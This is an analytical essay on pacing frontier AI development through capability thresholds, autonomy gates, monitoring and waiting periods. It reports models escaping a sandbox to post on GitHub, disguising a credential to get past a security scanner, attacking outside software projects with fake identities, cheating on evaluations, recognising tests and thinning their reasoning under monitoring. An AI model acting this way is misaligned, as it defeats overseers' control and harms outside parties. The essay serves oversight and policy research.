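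Pachocki lists several weaknesses himself. One is that companies cannot easily compare their scores, because they use different training data and test sets and divide text into tokens differently. For example, two models might predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, each with a total uncertainty of 200 in natural-log units. If the first divides the passage into 250 tokens and the second into 200 longer ones, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00, so the second looks much weaker.

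Microsoft showed that a direct comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set and reported 0.819, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, suggested that other companies might need to report bits per byte, which divides total uncertainty by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. In the example above, both models would score 0.29. Companies would still need a shared test set, and OpenAI's rivals are unlikely to want a permanent one taken from OpenAI's code. Once a test set is public, a company could train on similar text and raise its score without making its model generally more capable.

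A more serious weakness is that perplexity does not measure improvements made after pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do, as Pachocki acknowledges, but does not reduce its perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* finds strong evidence of this in OpenAI's own graph, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart. In that time OpenAI's models learned to reason through hard problems, and nearly all of their progress came from post-training. If the industry had set a limit just below GPT-4's score in 2023, none of those gains would have triggered it.

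Even when perplexity improves, nobody can predict which abilities will appear. Mowshowitz accepts that the mathematical breakthroughs came with lower perplexity, but he doubts this proves that lower perplexity caused them, since many other things were improving too. Google DeepMind researchers also objected, according to PYMNTS, that low perplexity does not show that a model's answers are accurate. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it held out little text for the test. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely.

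The last difficulty is how to space the limits. Some text is unpredictable, so no model can reach a log-perplexity of zero, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. If it were 0.60, the fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, while an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the lowest possible score, so evenly spaced limits would allow bigger and bigger jumps.

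Perplexity still has one important advantage over compute: it improves when researchers find more efficient methods as well as when they use more chips. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus made this point in a personal capacity, calling perplexity "directionally much better than just compute". OpenAI wants to use it alongside other evaluations. A sudden fall in perplexity would be a good reason to test a model for unexpected abilities, but high perplexity should not excuse anyone from testing.

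### Why the first threshold is about monitoring

OpenAI wants the test at the first threshold to focus on monitorability, or how reliably people can detect what a model is doing and why. It says models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. An important current method is to read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. Pachocki expects the main ways of checking alignment to get worse between 0.70 and 0.68, while models get better at recognising tests. He suggests a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as one milestone.

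It makes sense to put monitoring first because evidence about most other safeguards depends on noticing when they fail. A developer that cannot monitor a model also cannot check whether its alignment training or sandbox worked.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra illustrates the problem. OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in monitoring when it launched the model, and The Rundown AI concluded from its safety findings that a model may keep within its limits better on one test while another test shows that it has become harder to supervise. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 10 of every 1,000 tasks and the monitor catches nine of those cases. Its successor misbehaves in only five, but the monitor catches two. The new model behaves twice as well, yet undetected failures have risen from one to three. A company that looked only at the rate of misbehaviour would approve the new model with more confidence than the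 old one. (These figures are invented and say nothing about the size of the effect in Astra.)

The Rundown AI is a newsletter interpreting findings from OpenAI's own tests, so the findings are better evidence that the two measures can diverge than of how badly Astra's monitors perform. The possibility of divergence is enough to justify testing monitoring separately. Days after the launch, Pachocki warned that the industry's safety methods could not support maximum speed indefinitely.

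### Amodei's checkpoints

Amodei had proposed a similar structure in September but did not choose a single measure. According to NDTV Profit, his checkpoint system would require evidence that a model has specific safety properties once it reaches a defined level of capability, before it can advance or be released to users. He also considered limits on training hardware and on using AI to improve AI, but thought companies might evade these more easily than assessments of behaviour.

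*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes pacing the last of five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the authorities could enforce the safety thresholds by blocking a model's training as well as its deployment. The authorities would then act as the judge that OpenAI's plan lacks. But Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic prefers capability evaluations to perplexity without naming a concrete alternative. Without one, a regulator would have to choose the levels, and companies would have good reason to argue over them.

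Anthropic has been more specific about harm. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft bill, obtained by Politico, that would block models threatening more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill's financial threshold is a tenth of Karnofsky's lower figure, so it would cover smaller disasters. But a harm threshold also needs a probability, because a one-in-ten chance of losing $1 billion would justify stopping almost anything, while businesses ordinarily accept a one-in-a-million chance of the same loss.

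### Limits on risk

The AI Futures Project tries to supply that probability. A week or so after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, it published four tentative options in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which run from the simplest to the most ambitious:

1. The government temporarily stops companies from improving frontier models, for example by making them use all their compute to serve outside customers.
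2. Companies must use at least, say, 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish. The government adjusts these shares as it measures capabilities.
3. Companies may use only older or less capable models for AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. Each company must keep its estimated risk below a fixed level, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

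The group suggests starting with the first and moving to the last through either the second or the third. Only the first is a full pause, and the government could impose it without waiting for any measured trigger. The second uses a general capability score differently from OpenAI's plan, in that a rise would lead to tighter shares of compute instead of a complete stop. The score might come from something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Publication is meant to spare auditors from separating safety research from capability research, because a company that secretly wanted to improve its models would pay for the work and then have to give the results to its competitors.

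The group regards all three as proxies for risk, which is what it wants to limit. Under the fourth option, several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate how much risk each company will create in the coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company. Unlike a fixed limit on compute, this would give companies incentives to reduce risk. A company could lower its risk by withdrawing a model that had tried to sabotage its successor, or by choosing a safer but less efficient design, and it could move faster if it had a strong safety case.

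The 1% figure comes from an illustration in which AI would take 18 months at full speed to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at virtually every intellectual task. The group puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if nobody slows down, and at about 40% if the United States reduces risk as far as it can while staying ahead of China. Spread over 18 months and three frontier companies, these risks average roughly 1% per company per month.

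A simple calculation gives nearly the same figure. If three companies each run an independent 1% risk every month, the combined risk reaches 40% after about 17 months. But the policy is supposed to slow companies down, which could lengthen the dangerous period. If that period lasted three years, the same monthly limit would allow a combined risk of about 66%, and the government would have to halve the limit to keep the total near 40%. A monthly cap therefore needs a limit on total risk as well, because the extra months of risk could cancel the safety gained by slowing down.

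The group admits that even 1% is enormously high. America's aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% risk spread evenly over a month is about 14,000 times greater per hour, and the accident could end human control of the future. But the group also thinks companies might find it extremely difficult to reduce the risk to 1%.

The risk estimates would be hard to defend. Suppose three assessors put Heron's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.8% and 3%. The average is 1.3%, so the company must stop. If the company persuades the government to drop the most pessimistic assessor, the average falls to 0.5% and work continues, although nothing about Heron has changed. Nobody can settle the dispute by waiting to see which assessor was right, because even one catastrophe would be unacceptable.

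Companies would put pressure on the assessors. The AI Futures Project also warns that a hostile government could use subjective estimates to punish a particular company, which is harder with a compute rule that applies to everyone. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. He says Anthropic has already written one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy for its real decisions. These are good reasons not to make a risk estimate the only trigger. It would be safer as an additional trigger, so that a high estimate could start a pause but a low estimate could not cancel a pause that a capability test had started.

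### Leaving room between tests

Whichever measure a rule uses, the model can improve between tests. Suppose a rule is meant to pause development before a model can work alone on tasks that would take a skilled person 100 hours. The length of the tasks Heron can do doubles every four months, and its developer tests it every three. That length can therefore grow by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.68, between tests, so the trigger must be no higher than 100/1.68, or about 60 hours.

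If Heron scores 59 hours in January, just under the trigger, it can reach about 99 hours by the April test, and the developer pauses just in time. If the trigger were 80 hours, Heron could score 79 in January and pass 100 about six weeks later, halfway to the next test.

The general formula is trigger = limit × 2^(−*t*/*d*), where *t* is the longest time between a test and an effective pause that responds to the next one, and *d* is the doubling time. Changing either has a large effect:

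| Doubling time | Longest delay | Growth during the delay | Highest safe trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | 1.19-fold | 84% of the limit |
| 4 months | 3 months | 1.68-fold | 60% |
| 4 months | 4 months | 2-fold | 50% |
| 2 months | 3 months | 2.83-fold | 35% |

The third row shows what happens if the developer tests every three months but needs another month to analyse the results and stop work. The last row shows why a trigger can become unsafe without being reworded. If faster AI research halves the doubling time, a margin that was just sufficient becomes far too small. A company that objects to a wide margin can narrow it by testing more often, which allows a higher trigger and fewer unnecessary pauses.

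The 60% figure assumes that the ability grows smoothly at a known rate, that the test measures it accurately, that the pause takes effect on the day of the test, and that everyone knows where the dangerous level is. None of these assumptions is quite true. A new training run or better tools may triple an ability in one step, and testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do. If they might measure only 80% of Heron's true ability, the trigger has to fall from 60 hours to about 48.

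The percentage also makes sense only for a quantity with a meaningful zero, such as hours of work. A perplexity trigger set at 60% of the limit would be meaningless, because a lower score is better and nobody knows the floor. The margin would have to be a number of points above the limit. If log-perplexity were falling by 0.01 a month and tests were three months apart, a limit of 0.70 would need a trigger at 0.73, and a wider margin as soon as the fall accelerated.

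## Testing before a system is given more autonomy

A gate requires a system to keep its present tools, task length and supervision until it passes the tests for the next step, whereas a capability threshold lets a developer continue until a model becomes too strong for its safeguards. If Heron edits files with an engineer's approval, for example, it must pass a gate before it may edit them alone overnight. Failing is a small conditional pause, since it stops only the next increase in autonomy and everyone can go on using Heron as before. This is much less disruptive than halting a training run, so a company can have several gates.

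A pass covers only the combination of weights, tools and permissions that the testers examined. A new version of the model should therefore start again at a lower level of autonomy, even if the previous version had reached the highest level.

### A ladder with five levels

Heron's developer might use a ladder like this one:

| Level | What Heron may do | Tests before it starts | Evidence needed | Fallback |
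|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advice | Answer questions; people do the work | Dangerous requests; tasks it cannot complete | It refuses reliably and admits what it has not done | Testers only |
| 2. Approved actions | Use tools, with a person approving each action | Office tasks with vague instructions and costly mistakes | It asks first and describes its actions accurately | Advice only |
| 3. Short tasks alone | Work for up to an hour in a sandbox, on copies of files | Blocked actions, warnings and planted shortcuts | No attempts to get round a block; outside attackers fail to break the sandbox | Approval for each action; restore the files |
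| 4. Long tasks alone | Work for days with company code and accounts, but no internet | Full-length tasks; misbehaviour planted to test the monitor | It still follows early instructions at the end; the monitor has a known catch rate | Stop sessions, cancel passwords, return to level 3 |
| 5. Long tasks with network access | Work for days and reach outside systems | A simulated internet, then a real but restricted connection | No action against outsiders under clear or vague instructions; live blocking works | Cut the connection, return to level 4 |

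Developers already have tests for most of these levels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, compares Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on many of them. One test suited to level 1 removes a search tool that the task needs and checks whether the model admits the tool is missing. Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as Astra. For level 2, OpenAI used workplace tasks that made mistakes easy but could always be finished safely. Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of runs and Astra in 3.4%. When the models also had a written policy on when to ask the user, the rates fell to 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra.

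Two tests for level 3 show why a gate needs more than one test. In the first, a second model reviewed an action and refused it. Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In the second, the environment gave a warning, such as an access-denied message. Astra looked for a way round it in 19% of runs, and Sol in 64%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had turned off the surrounding safeguards, but a developer that ran only the first test would have concluded that Astra respects limits.

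Test results from one level of autonomy do not carry over to the next, because a longer task gives a model more chances to fail. Suppose Heron has a 0.1% chance of doing something unacceptable in each hour of work. It would pass 99.9% of one-hour tests but fail in 9.5% of 100-hour tasks. This assumes the hourly risk stays the same, but a model that has been stuck for three days may be more likely to try something it shouldn't.

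### Why a test before public release comes too late

The clearest example is OpenAI's long-running model, which misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI gave the details on 20 July 2026, about two months after announcing that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to publish on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted its method. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cite it. The leak did little damage, but closing the entry would have been no more effective if the model had published customer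 data.

In another case the model tried to recover other systems' private answers to a problem. A security scanner blocked it, so it disguised the credential it was using and stated openly that this was to get past the scanner.

All of this happened before the public had access, so a gate at public release could not have prevented it. A gate before internal use would have been early enough, but the model would probably have passed the tests OpenAI had at the time. The damage was limited because few people were using the model and OpenAI was monitoring their use. The company paused internal use and built the new tests and whole-task monitor described earlier. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained this one to do better. It then restored access for a limited group, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the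 safeguards.

The replay test that supported this decision had weaknesses. One action the new safeguards missed was a command to shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine. OpenAI rated it low severity, and it did no harm because it timed out. That rating seems too low, because a gate should count what a model attempts, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

Anthropic conducted a 24-hour review of its Mythos Preview model before allowing wider internal use as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Anthropic acknowledged that long tasks on a network were hard to test in so short a time. A four-day task takes four days to test, even if a developer runs a thousand copies at once. The institute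 concludes that developers should rely less on testing before deployment and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

By September OpenAI had changed its procedure so that Astra models had to pass alignment tests before anyone used them internally as coding agents. The models then went through a restricted first stage. OpenAI also paused internal work that did not yet comply with the new safeguards.

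### Astra in a simulated internet

The best evidence about level 5 comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Astra before its release. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) examined whether the model would attack outsiders to finish an assigned task. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by corrupting software that the target relies on.

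AISI had a language model write 100 scenarios, most of which placed Astra partway through a difficult hacking exercise. Astra received a summary of many failed attempts and instructions listing the networks it was allowed to attack. The public internet was not on the list, although a connection seemed to be available. Other language models simulated the tools, websites and people, so Astra's actions could not reach a real system. AISI ran each scenario five times, with up to 200 turns per run. It switched off the cyber classifiers, which are filters designed to block hacking, to see what Astra would do without them.

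Astra sometimes wrote malicious code for an outside software project, invented identities and used them to deceive the project's developers. It launched an attack with malicious code in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never did. The figures may understate the tendency, since some runs reached their limit while the model was still trying to set up an account. But AISI chose situations likely to provoke the behaviour, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often it would occur in ordinary tasks.

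Clearer instructions reduced attacks. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks in early testing and added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The true rate with the added sentence could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%, and even 2% is too high for a system with real network access. The tests required before a system gets more autonomy should also include vague instructions, because busy engineers will write them.

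In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs. Nobody was there to answer, so the software sent its standard reply, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, including some in which it had noted that the message was probably automatic. A company can easily fix this part of the problem by having its software refuse any request that no person has answered, but that would not help with Sol and GPT-5.5, which never asked for permission.

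The main doubt about the experiment is whether Astra attacked because it realised that the targets were simulated. It often discussed whether they were, sometimes pointed out real mistakes in the simulation, and sometimes gave those mistakes as its reason for going ahead. But it also attacked targets it had described as probably real. In one case it miscounted a 64-character code as 63 characters and took the supposedly missing character as a sign of a simulation. Its remarks about simulation may therefore have been excuses rather than the reason it attacked.

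At launch, OpenAI reported that Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) of an earlier version of the experiment. AISI then made the simulation considerably more realistic, and the attack rate more than doubled. If Astra had attacked mainly because it recognized the simulation, the rate should have fallen. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because other parts of the test may have changed too.

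OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite result. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking problems and planted a shortcut in the surrounding test system, which they could take only by attacking something outside the task. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Astra therefore looks far safer than its predecessor in one test and more dangerous in the other, although both tests concern a model stuck on a hacking exercise. OpenAI says its result does not show that Astra would respect limits elsewhere. A developer free to choose the test for its gate could have obtained either result. The rule should name the tests in advance and treat the worst result as decisive until somebody has explained it.

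### A test that did harm

AISI had good reason to use a simulation. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and its *Incident Report* found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, spread over 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Many of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so they are not 19 separate pieces of evidence.

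In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept it. Another agent left public messages for other agents working on the same exercise, and some of those agents found and used them. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

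AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. No agent had escaped from its sandbox. AISI had also switched off the cyber classifiers, and OpenAI adds that nobody had told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet connection. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but agents misbehaved in runs without that fault too. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison found the result entirely unsurprising under these conditions. That is a reasonable view, but many companies also run agents with internet access and incomplete instructions.

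The activity began on 25 July. Nobody was watching the exercise as it ran, so AISI didn't notice until 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

Putting Heron on the open internet to test whether it is safe at level 5 gives it level 5 autonomy before it has passed the test. Testers can avoid this by expanding access in stages. They can start with a simulation, then allow a connection to a few approved sites, and grant wider access only if live monitoring can block an action as it happens. AISI has adopted much of this approach. It now requires staff to justify any internet access, is introducing live monitoring, and is adding checks that each task can be solved in the intended way.

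Configuration errors remain a danger, as in the evaluations where Anthropic's models reached real companies through a connection that was supposed to be off. In December 2026, AISI reported a test that used a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with the internet switched off. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, a set-up mistake still gave the models more access inside the simulation than intended. The mistake was harmless because the models had no way out of the simulation.

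### Three scores for one model

Cheating can make a test result almost impossible to use. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

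| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all; the attempt is discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | None reported |

METR regards none of these figures as a robust measurement. The middle interval extends past five years of full-time work because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks. A rule that stopped development at 60 hours would be triggered by the second and third figures but not by the first. METR judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but had to base this on the general trend and on scores from other benchmarks, which OpenAI supplied.

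How to count a cheating attempt depends on what the result is for. If a developer wants to know how capable Heron is, counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability, since Heron might have solved the task honestly had no shortcut existed. A capability trigger should therefore use the highest plausible score. If the developer wants to know whether Heron can be trusted to work alone, the cheating is itself a reason to keep it at a lower level of autonomy. A cautious rule would treat the attempt as grounds for restricting Heron in both cases.

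In July AISI reported that every model it had tested on hacking tasks tried to cheat at least sometimes. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a rate of 12.6% for Sol. AISI reads the records of its published tests by hand to catch these attempts, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, it has missed none. Nobody can fully check this, because successfully hidden cheating would leave no sign that a reader would recognise.

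### What 300 clean runs establish

The rule of thumb given earlier, that *n* clean runs support a failure rate below about 3/*n*, comes from a short calculation. Suppose Heron completes 300 independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with it, we set this chance to 5%:

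(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

So at 95% confidence the failure rate could still be nearly 1%. Over a million uses, that would mean about 10,000 failures. Heron's actual rate may be far lower, but the test has not shown that.

The rule should fix the number of runs and permitted failures before testing starts. If Heron fails once, the developer needs about 470 runs in total, rather than 300, to support the same 1% limit. Repeated attempts are a bigger problem. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If the developer repeats the test ten times, making small changes that don't lower the failure rate, the chance of passing at least once is about 40%. Every attempt therefore has to be recorded, including those before the pass.

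The limit of 1% also rises if the runs were less informative than they looked:

| What the 300 clean runs were really like | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, realistic and fully monitored | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 60 scenarios, each run five times with near-identical results | 4.9% | 49,000 |
| Heron recognised half as tests and behaved well for that reason | 2.0% | 20,000 |
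| The monitor notices only half of all failures | 2.0% | 20,000 |
| All three problems together | 19% | 190,000 |

In the last row, only 30 scenarios are informative, and the monitor would miss half the failures in those. A developer could truthfully report 300 runs without an observed failure and still know very little about how often the system fails.

In its largest test of Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra redo the last turn of each. A monitor flagged 34 of the results (0.063%), compared with 73 for Sol, for conduct that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. It found no cases of the most serious kind, in which the action is part of a broader harmful plan. By the formula above, the true rate of these most serious cases should be below about 55 in a million.

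That is a much stronger result than a few hundred test runs could give. But Astra redid only one turn of each task, so the test provides little evidence of what the model might do on its third day of working alone. The count also depends on the monitor, which judges the model mainly by its written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

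### Models that recognise a test

More test runs won't help if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained models to avoid covert misbehaviour. The misbehaviour fell sharply, but the models often recognised that they were being tested. The researchers found that this recognition itself reduced misbehaviour, so some of the apparent improvement might disappear in real use.

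The problem has since grown. Apollo examined a near-final version of Astra, and in 41.1% of samples the model's reasoning mentioned that it was probably in a test, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. The figure was 50.6% when Astra could reason for as long as possible. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra recognised the tests so often and Apollo had only three days to examine it.

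OpenAI tried to separate the two effects in its replay of staff tasks. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of those tasks and Sol in 2.8%. After removing every task in which either model showed this awareness, OpenAI still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra than for Sol. This makes it less likely that test recognition explains the whole improvement, but it still could, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

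Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. If it thinks its surroundings are fake, it may be careless about harm, as Astra possibly was in AISI's simulation. Because the bias can go either way, testers can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin to the failure rate.

Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR because it showed that OpenAI could detect and report such conduct. If a later model misbehaves much less, it may be better aligned or better at avoiding detection. METR says that testing before deployment cannot distinguish between the two without deep access to a company's internal systems. A rule that only requires fewer failures each time would pass both kinds of model.

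### Smaller steps after the test

Better tests are part of the solution. OpenAI makes its replay realistic by starting from real work. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the genuine version from each pair, the model chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation. AISI improved its simulation by letting the model that ran it go back and fix mistakes that Astra had noticed.

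Developers can also build tests from past failures, as OpenAI did for its long-running model. AISI recommends this too but, as quoted in Help Net Security, warns that testers must also find failures no earlier model has shown, which it calls "an urgent and open technical question". Tests go out of date quickly. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts.

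A staged rollout shows how a system performs on real tasks, which no test can do. Suppose Heron passes its gate for level 4, and the developer first lets 50 engineers use it for 20 tasks a day each, or 1,000 tasks a day in total. If Heron's failure rate is 1%, which is consistent with its 300 clean runs, about ten failures should occur on the first day, and the developer can return it to level 3 that evening. If there are no failures in 30 days, or 30,000 tasks, the failure rate for such tasks is probably below one in 10,000. Any failures during this stage can affect real people and systems, so Heron should be permitted to take only actions that the company can undo.

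How much a developer learns from the rollout depends on how well it is monitored. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor can recognise many highly destructive actions from the actions alone. Subtler misconduct, such as deliberately doing poor safety research, looks much like an honest mistake unless the model's reasoning reveals it. In one test, when Astra was told that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it wrote less of it and occasionally went undetected as a result. Before each new level of autonomy, a developer should therefore plant known misbehaviour in ordinary work and measure how much of it the monitor catches. Blocking an action outright is safer where even one miss would be unacceptable, as with deleting backups or contacting strangers.

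A system must also be able to move down the ladder. If Heron attacks an outside system at level 5, the company should cut its network access immediately, before discussing whether the attack was serious. Heron can return to level 5 after the developer has found the cause, turned the failure into a new test and repeated the whole gate. The whole gate is necessary because passing the new test alone would show only that Heron no longer makes that particular mistake.

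## Waiting periods before a new model helps build the next one

AI research has wider consequences than any other work a company can give a new model, because it affects every later model. In November 2026, Amodei proposed that developers wait a set number of days before using a new model for AI research.

### The feedback loop

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which then speed up the next round. At Heron's developer, one round might go like this:

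1. Engineers finish training Heron 1 and let the research staff use it.
2. Heron 1 writes training code, runs experiments and prepares data for Heron 2.
3. The researchers can try more ideas each week, so they find improvements sooner.
4. They finish Heron 2 earlier than they could have without Heron 1.
5. Heron 2 takes over the research work, and the next round goes faster still.

When a model helps build the next one, people still choose the goals and approve the training runs. In full recursive self-improvement, a model would build its successor with no human involvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei calling that "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". He thinks current models can't do it but may be able to soon.

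AI models already do part of the work of building their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress because a model can write a lot that adds little, and METR's estimate of a doubling in the pace of improvement is probably closer to the truth. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* describes a comparison with a very small sample, in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers each spent five to seven days on one open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% and the researchers by 23%.

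*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* lists three things that could slow the loop of AI models helping to build their successors, even without a required waiting period: improvements get harder to find, each new model takes time to train from scratch, and experiments need a lot of computing power. It treats none of these as decisive, and suggests that software progress could become perhaps ten times faster once AI fully automates the research.

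Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* argues that some of the most extreme risks may appear only after this acceleration, when models far surpass experts in hacking, persuasion and strategy. A model doing AI research could also sabotage it, or train its successor to share its aims. A waiting period helps with both problems because researchers must keep using an older, slower model, and testers can examine the new one before it works on its successor's code.

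### Fourteen days, or 60 to 90

Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days between training a frontier model and using it for research on future ones. He compares the wait to a control rod, which engineers lower into a nuclear reactor to slow the chain reaction. According to Freedom Bunker, a qualified agency could extend the period.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period. It covers any newly trained model that advances the frontier but exempts safety work. Staff could use a new Claude model to look for flaws in a monitor on the first day, but they would have to wait 14 days before using it to speed up the next pretraining run.

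The wait is meant to give people time to study the model. Fourteen days is a big improvement on the 24 hours Anthropic allowed for Mythos Preview, but it leaves room for only three four-day tasks in a row. Sixty days leaves room for fifteen, so testers could find a fault, have engineers correct it and run the same long task again. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), a LessWrong post by Anna Wang, similarly proposes a minimum of 10 days that might rise to 90. Wang expects problems involving long tasks, memory or swarms of agents to take longer to surface as models improve.

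Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes the gap between Anthropic's 14-day wait and Amodei's 60 to 90 days to pressure from investors and competitors. That is plausible, because a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, while a law would hold back all American companies together. Amodei says that even a short delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen its wait.

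### How much time a wait would buy

A developer that waits 60 days before using a new model for research loses less than 60 days of progress, since its staff keep working with the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect using the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, which simulates how quickly AI would advance once it does much of the research. In the simulation, a 60-day wait after every frontier model delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Gould and Bostock say the delays are this short because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one.

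As a simplified example, suppose each new Heron requires 180 days of research at the speed staff could manage with the model before Heron 1, and each Heron makes research 1.5 times as fast as the model before it. Engineers finish Heron 1 on day 0. If they can use it at once, they finish Heron 2 after 180/1.5 = 120 days. If they have to wait 60 days, they do the first 60 days of research with the old model. The remaining 120 days' worth takes 120/1.5 = 80 days with Heron 1, so they finish on day 140, 20 days later than they would have without the wait.

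The table continues the calculation. Its last column shows what would happen if all research stopped during each wait.

| Model | Finished with no wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 60-day halt to all research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron 2 | Day 120 | Day 125 | Day 140 | Day 180 |
| Heron 3 | Day 200 | Day 209 | Day 240 | Day 320 |
| Heron 4 | Day 253 | Day 267 | Day 313 | Day 433 |
| Heron 5 | Day 289 | Day 308 | Day 367 | Day 529 |
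| Heron 6 | Day 313 | Day 336 | Day 404 | Day 613 |

By Heron 6, the 60-day wait has delayed development by about three months and the 14-day wait by about three weeks. A complete halt would have delayed it by 300 days.

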